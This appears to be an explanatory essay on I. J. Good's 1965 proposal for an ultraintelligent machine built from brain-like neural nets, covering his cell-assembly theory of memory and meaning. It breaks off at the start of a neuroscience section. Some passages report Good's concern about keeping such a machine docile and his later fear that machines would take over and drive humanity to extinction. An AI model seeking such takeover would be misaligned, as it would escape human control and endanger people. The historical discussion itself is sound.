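# Irving Good's proposal to reach superintelligence through artificial neural circuits modelled on the brain

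## What did Irving Good propose?

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician and statistician who argued in the early 1960s that people could build a machine more intelligent than themselves, probably by borrowing from the brain. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines Good's "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought the first one would most likely contain a vast artificial neural net, a network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Most writers now use the term "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

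Good's parents, Polish Jews living in London, named him Isadore Jacob Gudak. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, took a doctorate there, and in May 1941 joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. There he worked with Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma ciphers. He later moved to the mathematician Max Newman's group, whose work on other German ciphers led to Colossus, an early electronic computer. James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that Turing and Good were already discussing intelligent machines and an automatic chess player at Bletchley. After the war Good lectured at Manchester, returned to government codebreaking until 1959, held a fellowship at Oxford from 1964, and left for Virginia in 1967.

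Good was a Bayesian statistician. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as evidence comes in. He was one of the few statisticians who accepted this view around 1950. It influenced everything he wrote about machines, because he defined reasoning as logic plus probability and expected both brains and machines to do a lot of estimating.

Good developed the long paper over about five years. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) records a lecture he gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a short chapter in an anthology of half-worked-out ideas, covered some of the same material for a wider public. He based the long paper on talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He finished a first draft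 in April 1963 and a slightly amended one in May 1964. The paper appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers* and is usually cited as Good (1965).

### Neurons and artificial neurons

A neuron is a nerve cell. Branches called dendrites carry signals towards the cell body, and a fibre called the axon carries the cell's own signal to other cells. That signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that the neuron produces either in full or not at all. After a spike, the cell needs about a thousandth of a second before it can fire again. Neurons affect one another through junctions called synapses, some of which excite the receiving cell while others inhibit it. In the simplified version Good gave his audience at IBM, a neuron fires when the stimulations it receives within a short period outnumber the inhibitions by more than some threshold.

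An artificial unit reduces this to arithmetic. Each input x has a weight w, a number that stands in for the strength of a synapse, and the unit has a threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an artificial neuron has three inputs with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6, and a threshold of 0.7. If only the first two inputs are on, their weights add up to 0.9 and the neuron fires. If the third, which is inhibitory, is also on, the sum falls to 0.3 and the neuron does not fire. Changing the third weight to −0.1 raises the sum to 0.8, so the neuron fires with all three inputs on. An artificial neural net learns through such changes in its weights, without anyone rewriting a program. Following the psychologist Donald Hebb, Good assumed that the brain also learns this way, through changes in the strengths of its synapses, and that long-term memory lies in the pattern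 of those strengths.

Psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was the neural net that people were talking about in 1958. Its sensory points formed a crude retina and fed a layer of association units through random connections, and those units drove a few response units. When the machine gave a response that the experimenter liked, reinforcement strengthened the association units that had produced it. Good was not greatly impressed. The machine could apparently tell shapes in the left half of its field from shapes in the right half, and it was rumoured to tell squares from circles, but Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. Good put the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's contributions, because it had brought in publicity and a grant of $100,000.

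He supported the work all the same. Barrat cites a 1996 interview in which Good recalled having thought neural networks "as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine". (Barrat dates IBM's request for an assessment of the perceptron to 1960, but Good had lectured to IBM on it in December 1958.)

### The argument

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He argued that one would be enough. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, and an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities, so it could design better machines than people can. He expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. People would then not need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

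The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since there is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. His answer to Bowden depends on that factor of two, but he gave no calculation for it. His estimate of the ultraintelligent machine's value was just as loose. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times that, which he called a "megakeynes", though he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

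To design the first machine, he continued, people need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He had been considering this choice for years. In the IBM lecture, Good had described two approaches: imitate the brain's physiology to some extent, or analyse the activities that people call intelligent and reproduce them on any suitable machine. Most researchers were taking the second approach, with programs for chess, draughts and geometry, but he favoured pursuing both. By 1962 he suspected that programming alone might not suffice and that the machine might need random-looking networks resembling the brain's. In the long paper, he judged it "most likely" that the machine would use such networks.

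Good arrived at this proposal largely by comparing the brain with computers. He estimated that the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses. He thought computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, which might make them a million times faster than the brain. He did not do the next calculation himself, but a processor that handles one thing at a time, a million times faster than a neuron, could keep up with a million neurons, so five billion neurons would take five thousand processors. If each neuron has a thousand synapses and each synapse needs its own operation, the number rises to five million. Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with an enormous number of parts working at once.

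Good also thought a computer would need to search its memory in parallel, as he believed the brain does, to recall information as readily as a person can. He estimated that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime. A computer of 1963 could already store that many without much difficulty, but it could not find the right one as readily as a person can.

Good then raised an objection to his own argument. Neurons are not fully reliable, and the brain copes through redundancy, so much of its activity may only guard against errors. A computer made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations and might get by without massive parallelism. Good's only reply was that a machine with most of its components idle at any moment is wasteful. This reply concerns efficiency and, as he admitted, leaves open whether a fast serial machine could do the job. Parallelism also does not by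 itself require a neural net, since many ordinary processors can run side by side. At this stage of the paper he merely assumed a net, "for definiteness".

Good's better reason for using a neural net concerns language. The machine would have to handle ordinary language well so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. One approach would be to design a canonical language, in which every statement reduces to a single standard form. Good thought this would be extremely difficult, perhaps logically impossible, and suggested that it might take an ultraintelligent machine. Designers who took this approach would also have to solve all the problems of semantics, the study of meaning, before building anything.

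Good thought a neural net could learn meaning from experience, by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, if its designers chose the right parameters and connected it properly to sense organs and limbs. Its instructor would need little more semantics than a parent or a schoolteacher does. Good based this on his "subassembly" theory of the brain, named after the small, tightly connected groups of neurons that he thought stay active after a larger group has died down. He claimed no more for it than "at least intuitive justification". His reason for preferring a neural net to other parallel machines therefore rests on a theory that he called speculative and wanted people to test.

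Good thought the main difficulty would come very early in the machine's education. He found a baby's ability to get to know objects and sounds more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual life, and he inferred that most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. In the 1962 chapter he had set the mark even lower, at a small lizard "totally unable to play draughts". He expected that going from the lizard to an ordinary baby would cost many times more, and that going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage.

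### The machine

Good warned that he was not offering a blueprint, and the paper contains very little electronics. Its most concrete engineering proposal concerns the connections between units. The net needs an immense number of these, and Good suggested using radio instead of wires. Many of the units would contain a microminiature radio transmitter and receiver, with a range much shorter than the machine itself. Two nearby units would be connected if the transmitter of one and the receiver of the other worked on the same frequency or close to it. More accurate tuning would make the connection stronger, so the accuracy of the tuning serves as the weight in the formula above. Reinforcing a connection would mean improving its tuning. Each receiver would need numerous filters because each unit has to receive from many others.

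Good wanted the net to have a large conventional computer "at its beck and call" for operations that people know how to formalise, and a big, slower information-retrieval system, because neither would add much to the total cost. In the IBM lecture, he had already imagined a general-purpose computer in symbiosis with partly random networks, and compared their division of labour to the one between the conscious and the unconscious mind. The machine could also keep a film of everything that happened to it, with accurate times, giving it perfect recall in addition to the net's own memory.

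Good also imagined giving the machine sight and touch for input and mechanical arms or legs for output, which would make it "something of a robot". His reason was that a human being would do much of the early teaching, and teaching goes better when both sides can see and touch what they are discussing.

Good suggested that if researchers could not work out mathematically how thin a cortex has to be, they might try an artificial net about 50 units thick and 10,000 by 10,000 across, starting with smaller ones. That is five billion units, the same as his count for the cortex. He also thought that money and complication could make up for a lack of ingenuity, so a well-designed machine with a billion components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and so might a carelessly designed one with ten trillion.

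### Three routes

Good's plan is easy to confuse with whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, which means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Emulation requires a map of that brain's neurons and synapses and a good account of what each of them does, but it may not require knowing why the whole arrangement is intelligent. Brain-inspired design means building a new machine on principles taken from the brain, without copying any particular brain, so the designer needs some idea of which principles matter. Engineers can also train artificial neural nets with little regard to the brain, keeping whatever units and training methods give good results. The likeness to biology may then go no further than the weighted sum. Much of deep learning, the training of many-layered nets by adjusting their weights to reduce a measured error or raise a reward, is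 done this way.

A difference between the machine and the brain is an error in an emulation, but in a brain-inspired machine it is an error only if the missing feature was useful. Engineers who train neural nets purely for performance have no reason to look for such differences.

By this test Good was a brain-inspired designer. In the IBM lecture he said the "64-million dollar question" was how far to imitate living processes, and he listed fifteen properties that a designer might or might not want. The list begins with the vast number of neurons and their connections, includes inhibition and the capacity for pain and pleasure, and ends with the effects of drugs and the possibility of mental illness. He was no closer to an answer in the long paper. He thought the brain's anatomy was very relevant, since evolution seemed unlikely to have left many useless parts in it, but the designer would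 have to guess which features matter for its operation and which are merely biochemistry.

Good mentioned brain emulation at least twice. In 1958 he pointed out that one might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. In the long paper he briefly mentioned simulating all the neurons of a brain, but he did not expect anyone to pay what it would cost. He did not describe a way to read the connections out of a living or dead brain, and without them, five billion simulated neurons would not be a copy of any particular person's brain.

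Good's proposal is harder to distinguish from trained neural nets in general. He expected his machine to learn most of what it knew through reinforcement, and he hoped its designers would therefore not need a theory of meaning. Anyone who trains a net today with the same hope shares that part of his approach, even if they have never studied the cortex. But Good also wanted designers to use the brain as a guide to the net's layout, its inhibitory connections and the way it holds a thought for a few seconds.

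In his conclusions, Good allowed that the first ultraintelligent machine might not contain an artificial neural net, and hoped that his theory would then still be useful to psychology. His prediction covered only the first machine, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones and he did not presume to guess "what principles they will devise".

Good does not seem to have called his programme "computational neurology". The phrase does not appear in the 1965 paper, the IBM lecture, the 1962 chapter or the abstract of his 1970 paper on the future of computers. The closest match in the 1965 paper is a reference to "J. Comp. Neurol.", where "Comp." stands for "Comparative". Good wrote of artificial neural nets and, in 1962, of "bionic" features. The established name for the mathematical and computational study of nervous systems is computational neuroscience, and his theory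 of recall would fit under it. His machine would not fit entirely, if at all, because computational neuroscientists mainly want to explain brains and he wanted to build something that outdid them. "Neurology" is less apt than "neuroscience" because it usually refers to the branch of medicine that treats disorders of the nervous system.

### Forecasts and later doubts

Good put dates on his expectations. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to about 1989. This guess was conditional on its happening within a hundred years, which he thought likely. In the 1962 chapter he guessed 1978. He also allowed there that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the hope of explosive progress would rest on specially bred human geniuses, but he bet against the ceiling.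 In the long paper he was more cautious about the date and considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected one within a few decades. Nobody had built one by the end of the century, which counts against his timing but much less against his view of what the machine would contain, since that view did not depend on the date.

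Good became more pessimistic about the consequences. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography. He submitted one written in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good recalled his opening sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

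The document is unpublished, so the evidence is Barrat's quotation from it. Barrat treats it as a reversal, which is fair to the famous first sentence but less so to the rest of Good's work. As early as the IBM lecture, Good had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In the 1965 paper he mentions the possibility that the human race will become redundant, and in 1970 he wanted people to start an association to deal with the dangers. He had seen both outcomes as possible from the beginning, but by 1998 he had changed his mind about which one to expect.

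## How did Good think the brain recalls and understands?

Good needed to explain how a brain stores, recalls and understands a word so that he could make it plausible that a neural net could learn what words mean. His explanation modifies a theory that Hebb published in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949).

Hebb proposed that a thought corresponds to activity in a large group of neurons, which he called a cell assembly. Neurons that are often active together strengthen the synapses between them, until activity in part of the group can set off the rest. Signals then travel round closed loops inside the group and keep it active for a while, which neuroscientists call reverberation. As Good describes the theory, all the neurons in an assembly can be active at least once within a quarter to half a second. An assembly often represents a word or a familiar phrase, and any neuron can belong to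 a great many assemblies.

In the IBM lecture, Good had cited an estimate that a single concept stays in the mind for about a quarter of a second. At about a thousandth of a second per neuron, a pulse could go round a closed circuit 100 or 200 times in that time. The zoologist J. Z. Young had suggested that the brain needs this repetition to change itself permanently. Good added that an idea simple enough to fit into one set of reverberating circuits would consolidate more easily than a complicated one, and that this may be why people naturally accept the simpler hypothesis.

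The opposite theory is that each concept has its own neuron. Good pointed out that a vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs that might become associated. With one neuron per word, every pair would need fibres in both directions, about 900 million in all, or the net would take too long to form new associations. He thought a machine with that many fibres would be too expensive to build. This argument is weak when applied to the brain, because a cortex with five billion neurons and thousands of synapses on each has trillions of synapses. His other argument, that nearly all the neurons would be idle at any moment, applies to both machines and brains. He also relied on the psychologist Karl Lashley, who had argued that millions of neurons take part in any act of recall and that each neuron contributes to many memories.

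### From one thought to the next

In Good's version of the theory, when someone hears the word "ferry", the assembly for that word becomes active and inhibits the rest of the cortex enough to keep any other assembly from becoming very active at the same time. After about half a second it tires and breaks up, but some of its subassemblies stay active for longer, typically about ten seconds. These subassemblies, those left over from earlier words, and current input from the senses all excite other assemblies to different degrees. One of these assemblies then takes over the cortex, and the cycle starts again.

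A ten-second sentence would therefore be a sequence of about 20 assemblies. Good supposed that conscious thoughts correspond to assemblies, and unconscious or "preconscious" ones to subassemblies. Two words are associated largely through the subassemblies they share. A well-established assembly needs only a small fraction of its subassemblies to set it off, and Good used this to explain why a practised reader does not have to look at all the print.

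Good expected subassemblies to exist because connections are bound to be denser in some parts of an assembly than in others, and a densely connected clump should reverberate for longer. He noticed that such a clump might instead exhaust itself sooner, but replied that its synapses would also tend to be stronger. This argument makes subassemblies plausible, though it doesn't establish that they exist or that they last ten seconds.

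He also discussed a rival explanation from Peter Milner, a student of Hebb's. When an assembly dies down, many of its neurons have received some stimulation but too little to make them fire. Milner called these "primed" neurons, and for the next few seconds they need less stimulation than usual. Good conceded that priming might be enough to explain how the brain works. He preferred subassemblies because they seemed a more natural explanation of the order in which assemblies fire, and because they fitted his ideas about communication.

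Good's best illustration is the recitation of pi. The mathematician Alexander Aitken and the songwriter Tom Lehrer could each recite several hundred digits. If a reciter has one assembly for each of the ten digits, the current digit alone cannot determine the next, because in 3.14159265358 the digit 5 comes before 9, before 3 and before 8. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, then any six consecutive digits among them determine the next one, and 415926 is always followed by 5.

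The brain then needs a record of the last six digits in the right order, which subassemblies with different lifetimes could supply. Suppose, for example, that each digit leaves six subassemblies and that one of them dies out at every later step. When the reciter has just said 415926, the 6 still has all six, the 2 has five, the 9 has four, the 5 has three, the 1 has two and the 4 has one. The number left for each digit shows how long ago its assembly fired, so the 21 active subassemblies together can select the assembly for the next digit, 5. Good suggested finding out how far reciters can slow down before losing their place, since this would give information about the number and lifetimes of the subassemblies.

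Good did not deal with what happens when a digit occurs twice among the last six. Its second firing reactivates all its subassemblies and wipes out the record of the first. About 85 per cent of random six-digit runs contain such a repeat. The remaining clues might still be enough to select the right digit most of the time, but the subassemblies would hold less information than the six digits do. Good did allow that a prodigy might have an assembly for each pair of digits, which would make repeats rarer.

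The psychologist Floyd Allport had raised a different objection to Hebb. He argued that if the assembly for a whole object grows out of the assemblies for its parts, people should perceive the whole and the parts equally vividly at the same time, and they don't. Good replied that the assembly for the whole contains only pieces of the assemblies for the parts, and also neurons that belong to none of them. The assembly for the whole can therefore be active without the assembly for any part being fully active. This answers Allport's objection if the assemblies do overlap in this way.

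### How much of the cortex does a word occupy?

Good estimated the size of an assembly by analogy with punched cards. Librarians at the time could index a document by punching holes in a card that had N positions. In superimposed coding, each index term has its own set of v randomly chosen positions, and the librarian punches the sets for all the document's terms into the same card. Some holes coincide, but this does little harm if N is large, because an irrelevant card will seldom have all the holes for a given term by chance.

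One term leaves a fraction 1 − v/N of the positions unpunched. If the terms are independent of one another, m terms leave (1 − v/N)^m. In the IBM lecture, Good had argued that the best card has half its positions punched, because this allows the greatest variety of patterns. A card with four positions, for example, has four patterns with one hole and six with two. Setting the unpunched fraction to one half gives

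(1 − v/N)^m = 1/2, and so v/N = 1 − 2^(−1/m).

For m = 20 the result is 0.034, or about 1/30. Good compared a position on the card to a neuron and a term to a word, and concluded that a word occupies about a thirtieth of the neurons in the cortex, or about 170 million out of five billion.

The algebra is sound, but applying it to brains instead of cards is a guess, and so is the value of m. Good chose 20 because the game of twenty questions is reasonably fair, which suggests that about 20 clues can identify something. If m were 10, the share would be 1/15, and if it were 40, about 1/58. The optimum also assumes that half of the positions are in use when 20 words are on the card at once, but in his theory only one assembly dominates at a time, and in a later example he supposes that a fifteenth of the cortex is active. He said that the figure was not much better than a guess.

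The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and others had found that electrically stimulating a small area of the cortex could stop a patient from recalling part of their vocabulary, which might suggest that words are stored locally rather than across a large network. Good answered that stimulation at special points might inhibit a large network. This is possible, so the experiments do not decide between the two views.

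### How synapses change

Good proposed a learning rule for long-term memory. Each synapse has only a few possible strengths. When a synapse helps activate or inhibit a neuron, its strength has a small probability of rising one step. When it goes unused for a certain time, its strength has a small probability of falling one step. The stronger the synapse is, the less likely it is to strengthen when used and the more likely it is to weaken when idle.

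Good gave no values for these probabilities. If the chance of a step up were 1 in 100, a single use would change about one per cent of the synapses involved. After 100 uses, a synapse would have a 63 per cent chance of having moved up at least once, assuming the chance stayed the same and there were no steps down. An assembly has so many neurons that changing a small fraction of the synapses could be enough to record an event.

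His figures also show why he wanted the steps to be rare. If each assembly contains a thirtieth of the neurons, two unrelated neurons will both belong to about one assembly in 900. At two assemblies a second, they would be used together every seven or eight minutes. If the synapse between them had five possible strengths and grew stronger each time, it would go from the weakest to the strongest in about half an hour. Soon most of the synapses in the cortex would be at their maximum and record nothing. Good designed the rule to avoid this, but he offered no measurements of real synapses to support it.

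The rule can explain forgetting, since unused synapses gradually weaken. It also led Good to expect that a story someone tells often will become simpler. Each telling strengthens the main synapses, while some of the weaker subassemblies lose their connection to the sequence, and details are lost with them. The rest becomes firmly fixed in memory, including any embellishments the teller has added. As a memory ages and loses its connections to the senses, it comes to resemble imagination.

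Good assumed that pleasure centres in the brain provide the reinforcement, but he did not say how they would change the probabilities. In a baby, he thought, they respond when a sound the baby makes matches one it has recently heard. His rule, however, counts a synapse as "successfully used" whenever it helps to activate or inhibit a neuron, whether or not the result is good. The rule also has no way to calculate how much each synapse contributed to a mistake, unlike backpropagation, the algorithm that engineers use to train most neural nets today.

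### Inhibition and central control

Hebb's original theory did not include inhibition. Milner saw that without it an active assembly would excite its neighbours, which would excite theirs, until the activity filled the cortex and there could be only one assembly. The brain avoids this partly with inhibitory neurons, which release a chemical called GABA that lowers the voltage inside the next neuron and keeps it from firing (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Milner assumed that neurons tend to inhibit those near them. Good pictured the resulting assembly as a three-dimensional fishing net stretched through the cortex, with inhibited neurons in the holes.

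Good thought it too restrictive to require every assembly to have the same net-like pattern, so he added a central control, an idea he took from Penfield. Penfield believed that a region beneath the cortex, which he called the centrencephalic system, governs the cortex's activity. In Good's version, this region stimulates the cortex when activity is low. An assembly fires when activity rises to a critical level and the active neurons, including those in the central region, suppress most of the others. The more active the cortex becomes, the more the central region inhibits the parts that are still inactive, so no assembly can take over the whole cortex.

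With this feedback, assemblies could have almost any shape and would all be roughly similar in size. Good also used the feedback to explain wakefulness and the slow electrical waves of sleep. Wakefulness would depend on the state of the central region. In sleep, if the central region alternately stimulates and damps a cortex that has little other input, and an assembly lasts half a second, each wave should also last about half a second. Good identified these waves with the delta rhythm. His explanation of the alpha rhythm, which appears when the eyes are closed, is less convincing. He put it at about five cycles a second, although the usual figure is about ten, and supposed that visual assemblies last a fifth of a second, apparently just to make the numbers agree.

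Good then asked how many inhibitory synapses a neuron could have. He made some assumptions that he called "provisional and artificial". Every pair of neurons is equally likely to be connected, each neuron has m inhibitory synapses, and a pulse at any one of these outweighs any number of excitatory pulses. Let b be the fraction of the cortex that is active. A random neuron escapes inhibition at one synapse with probability 1 − b, and at all m of them with probability (1 − b)^m. An active neuron must have escaped all of these and also the inhibition from the central region. The active fraction must therefore be smaller than the fraction that escapes:

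b < (1 − b)^m, and so m < log b / log(1 − b).

If the dominant assembly occupies 1/30 of the cortex and the leftover subassemblies another 1/30, then b = 1/15 and the formula limits m to about 39. An online transcript of the paper prints 52, which cannot be right for this value of b, since only about 1 neuron in 36 would escape inhibition with 52 inhibitory synapses. The transcript has other numerical errors, so this one may not be Good's.

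The inequality follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions are doubtful. In the IBM lecture, Good had described neurons that weigh excitation against inhibition, so that a single inhibitory pulse does not automatically stop a neuron from firing. The cortex has about 2^32 neurons, so a single cell would have to divide about 32 times to produce them. In the long paper, Good conjectured that a neuron gains one inhibitory synapse at each generation, 31 in all, which is well below the limit. But in the lecture he had used the same count of divisions to explain the number of dendrites, so it is not much evidence for either. He said that this example was far more speculative than the rest of the theory.

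The theory badly needed a proof that a cortex with realistic connections could hold a very large number of distinct assemblies. Good had no such theorems but said that someone should look for them.

### Choosing the right memory

Good compared recall to finding a document in a library. A person who is trying to remember a name thinks of clues, much as a reader lists index terms, and the brain finds the memory that best fits them. Neurons are too slow to check memories one after another, so he expected the search to run in parallel. The right memory brings further clues, such as where the person was at the time, and these usually settle any doubt. A wrong memory brings wrong clues, which can block the right memory for several seconds.

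Good first suggested using information theory to measure how strongly each clue evokes a memory. If a clue F makes an assembly A more likely to fire, the information that F gives about A is log[P(A|F) / P(A)], where P(A|F) is the probability of A given F. By Bayes' theorem, the logarithms for independent clues add up. The starting term, log P(A), would be the strength of the connection from the central region to A. But this logarithm is negative, so the brain would have to add a constant to it, and Good thought that would make the calculation too sensitive to small errors.

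He slightly preferred a measure from his own work on causation. It gives the tendency of an event F to cause an event E, here the firing of an assembly:

K = log[(1 − P(E)) / (1 − P(E|F))].

The formula compares the chance, without knowledge of F, that E will not happen with the chance that it will not happen given F. If F makes no difference to E, the two chances are equal and K is zero. Good illustrated the formula with a firing squad. Once the sergeant has given the order, each marksman has an independent tendency to kill the victim, who survives only if they all fail.

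Suppose that an assembly has a probability of 0.01 of being the next to fire, and that each of two clues on its own would raise this to 0.20. The strength of each clue, in natural logarithms, is log(0.99 / 0.80) = 0.213. If the clues are independent causes, their strengths add up to 0.426. Each clue multiplies the probability that the assembly is not the next to fire by 0.80/0.99, so together they reduce it from 0.99 to about 0.65, which leaves a probability of about 0.35 that the assembly fires next. Under the information measure, each clue makes the assembly 20 times as likely to fire next, so two independent clues would raise the probability from 0.01 to 4, which is impossible. Two clues this strong therefore cannot be independent in the sense that measure requires.

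K alone would still select the wrong assembly in some cases. Suppose the same clues raise the probability of a more common assembly from 0.30 to 0.40. The common assembly is now more likely than this one, but its K is only 0.154. Good therefore supposed that the central region adds −log(1 − P(E)) to each assembly's K, where P(E) is the assembly's initial probability. This adds 0.357 for the common assembly and 0.010 for the rare one, so the common one is selected with a total of 0.511 against 0.436. If no assembly reaches some threshold, either a new assembly forms or the next thought is a non sequitur.

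The addition rule is a mathematical result that holds for any events that satisfy the definition of independent causes. The claim that the brain uses anything like K is a guess. Good proposed that K's physical counterpart is the set of subassemblies that two assemblies share. Suppose A shares five equally strong subassemblies with B and four with C, and two of these belong to all three assemblies. If B and C have both just fired, the pull on A is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7, because the two subassemblies common to all three should count only once. Good did not show that such pulls would have the values that the formula for K requires.

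Good calculated how many words could interact through neurons shared by their assemblies. Two unrelated assemblies, each with a thirtieth of the cortex, share about 1/900 of it, or more than five million neurons. Six such assemblies share about seven neurons, and seven assemblies are unlikely to share any. Good concluded that the brain can handle interactions of up to about the sixth or seventh order. He did not consider this a great disadvantage, because statisticians can usually ignore high-order interactions. The calculation is correct given the figure of 1/30, but that figure was little better than a guess.

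People also see connections between words they have never met together. Good's example is that someone who associates "bus" with "fare" can see that "ferry" and "fare" go together in the same way. He thought this happens because an active assembly slightly excites those closely associated with it, and they slightly excite others. A cluster of related assemblies becomes a little active without any of them firing, and in time a new assembly may form to represent the cluster, perhaps with the word "vehicle" attached to it. Since none of this preparation is conscious, the new idea would seem to come as a flash of inspiration. Good said that making sure this process would work was one of the most vital problems in designing the machine, and he did not solve it.

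### Levels of memory and sleep

Computers have several levels of storage because a very large memory with instant recall would cost too much. Good supposed that human memory has levels for the same reason and proposed this list, which he described as conjectural:

| Level | How long it lasts | What holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | About half a second | The active assembly |
| Very short-term | Up to about 10 seconds, perhaps several minutes | Active subassemblies |
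| Short-term | From seconds or minutes to about a day | Primed neurons |
| Medium-term | From a day to about a month, or a week in people over 50 | Synaptic strengths, with little loss |
| Long-term | From a month to a hundred years | Synaptic strengths, with more loss of detail |

For the third level, Good needed priming to last for up to a day, but Milner thought it dies away after a few seconds. Good proposed that its duration varies greatly from neuron to neuron, but he gave no independent reason to expect such a range.

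Good also used subassemblies to explain sleep. In a sleepy person, a new assembly may not follow at once, so the previous one can recover and fire again from its own residues. He thought this was why drowsy thoughts repeat themselves. In dreams, the cortex may lack the energy for many full assemblies. Subassemblies are then less inhibited and combine more freely, which would explain why dreams are so imaginative and illogical. He also suggested that sleep gives half-formed subassemblies time to organise themselves, perhaps while the brain replays the most interesting sequences of the day. An ultraintelligent machine might need to rest for the same purpose, but should not be switched off.

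### Meaning

Good wanted to know what meaning physically consists of in a brain or a machine. He started from the philosopher John Wisdom's point that people call something a cow if it has enough of the properties of a cow, though perhaps no single property is essential. Good put this in terms of probability. A brown patch is more likely to be a cow if it has four protuberances that look like legs, and each protuberance is more likely to be a leg if it is attached to something that looks like a cow. This reasoning is circular, but it works in a neural net because the net's assemblies and subassemblies can strengthen one another.

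When someone hears a statement, it sets off a sequence of assemblies that leaves subassemblies behind. These change which assemblies are likely to fire next and for some time afterwards. Good thought this whole set of changed tendencies was the meaning of the statement for that person on that occasion. Two statements are close in meaning if they leave similar subassemblies behind, or if the subassemblies differ but have similar effects.

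He also gave a formula. Let H be the statement, and take a particular person in a particular frame of mind after a particular sequence of thoughts. For each assembly A that might fire next, calculate

log[P(A | told that H is true) / P(A | told that H is false)].

The meaning of H is the full collection of these values, for every possible assembly, frame of mind and previous sequence. Suppose H is "the bus is late", and the assembly for "taxi" has a probability of 0.06 of firing next if the person hears that the bus is late and 0.02 if they hear that it isn't. The ratio is 3, so the value is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. For "the bus is not late" the value is −1.1, so a statement and its negation have opposite meanings.

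Good compared being told a statement H with being told its opposite, rather than with being told nothing, because he did not want H's meaning to depend on what the person already believed. Someone who already expects the bus to be late might think of a taxi with probability 0.055 even without being told. The news then barely changes their thoughts, but they understand it as well as anyone else. Good used the comparison with being told nothing to measure a statement's "effectiveness".

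The formula is a precise proposal for what to count as meaning, though Good called it only a first approximation. It cannot separate what a statement means from whatever else it brings to mind. If the word "late" reminds a listener of a dead relative, that memory is part of the meaning for that listener. Good accepted this for subjective meaning. For literal meaning, he suggested taking the values over a group of "literal-minded" people and robots, but he did not say how to choose them without already knowing the literal meaning.

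Good thought the brain stores meanings because doing so saves space. He compared the process to a repeater on a telegraph line, which receives a distorted pulse and sends on a clean one. A listener similarly replaces a particular sound with a word, and then a particular series of words with their meaning, leaving less to remember at each stage. This fits the common experience of remembering for years what someone said but rarely their exact words.

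To estimate how much the brain saves by storing meanings instead of wordings, Good imagined that every proposition has 100 possible wordings, each with a separate representation in the brain. Storing the wordings would take 100 times as much room for the propositions. It would also take 10,000 times as many associations, since any of the 100 wordings of one proposition might have to lead to any of the 100 wordings of another.

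Good's multiplication is right, but he called the figure of 100 a pure guess, and he overstated the reduction by assuming entirely separate representations. Two wordings of the same proposition usually share most of their important words, so in his own theory their assemblies would share many subassemblies. He also left out the neurons that turn wordings into meanings. Even so, with only ten wordings per proposition, storing the meaning would still reduce the number of associations by a factor of 100. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would have to store meanings too.

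## How well does Good's theory of the brain fit present neuroscience?

Good thought that experiments could improve, prove or disprove his theory, and he expected them to be laborious and expensive. In 1963 nobody could identify the neurons involved in a particular memory or switch them on. Neuroscientists can now do both in mice. Using optogenetics, they give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then shine light on them to make them fire. They can also measure individual synapses, and record from single neurons in people who are awake. Experiments with these methods have supported some of Good's claims and counted against others, and a few remain untested.

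### Switching on a memory

If a memory is a group of neurons that were active together, then making the same neurons fire again should bring it back. Liu and colleagues tested this in mice whose active neurons can be tagged. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* explains that strong activity switches on a gene called c-fos and, in these mice, also produces a protein that can turn on the gene for a light-sensitive channel. The drug doxycycline blocks this last step, so the experimenters put it in the food and withdraw it only when they want to tag neurons.

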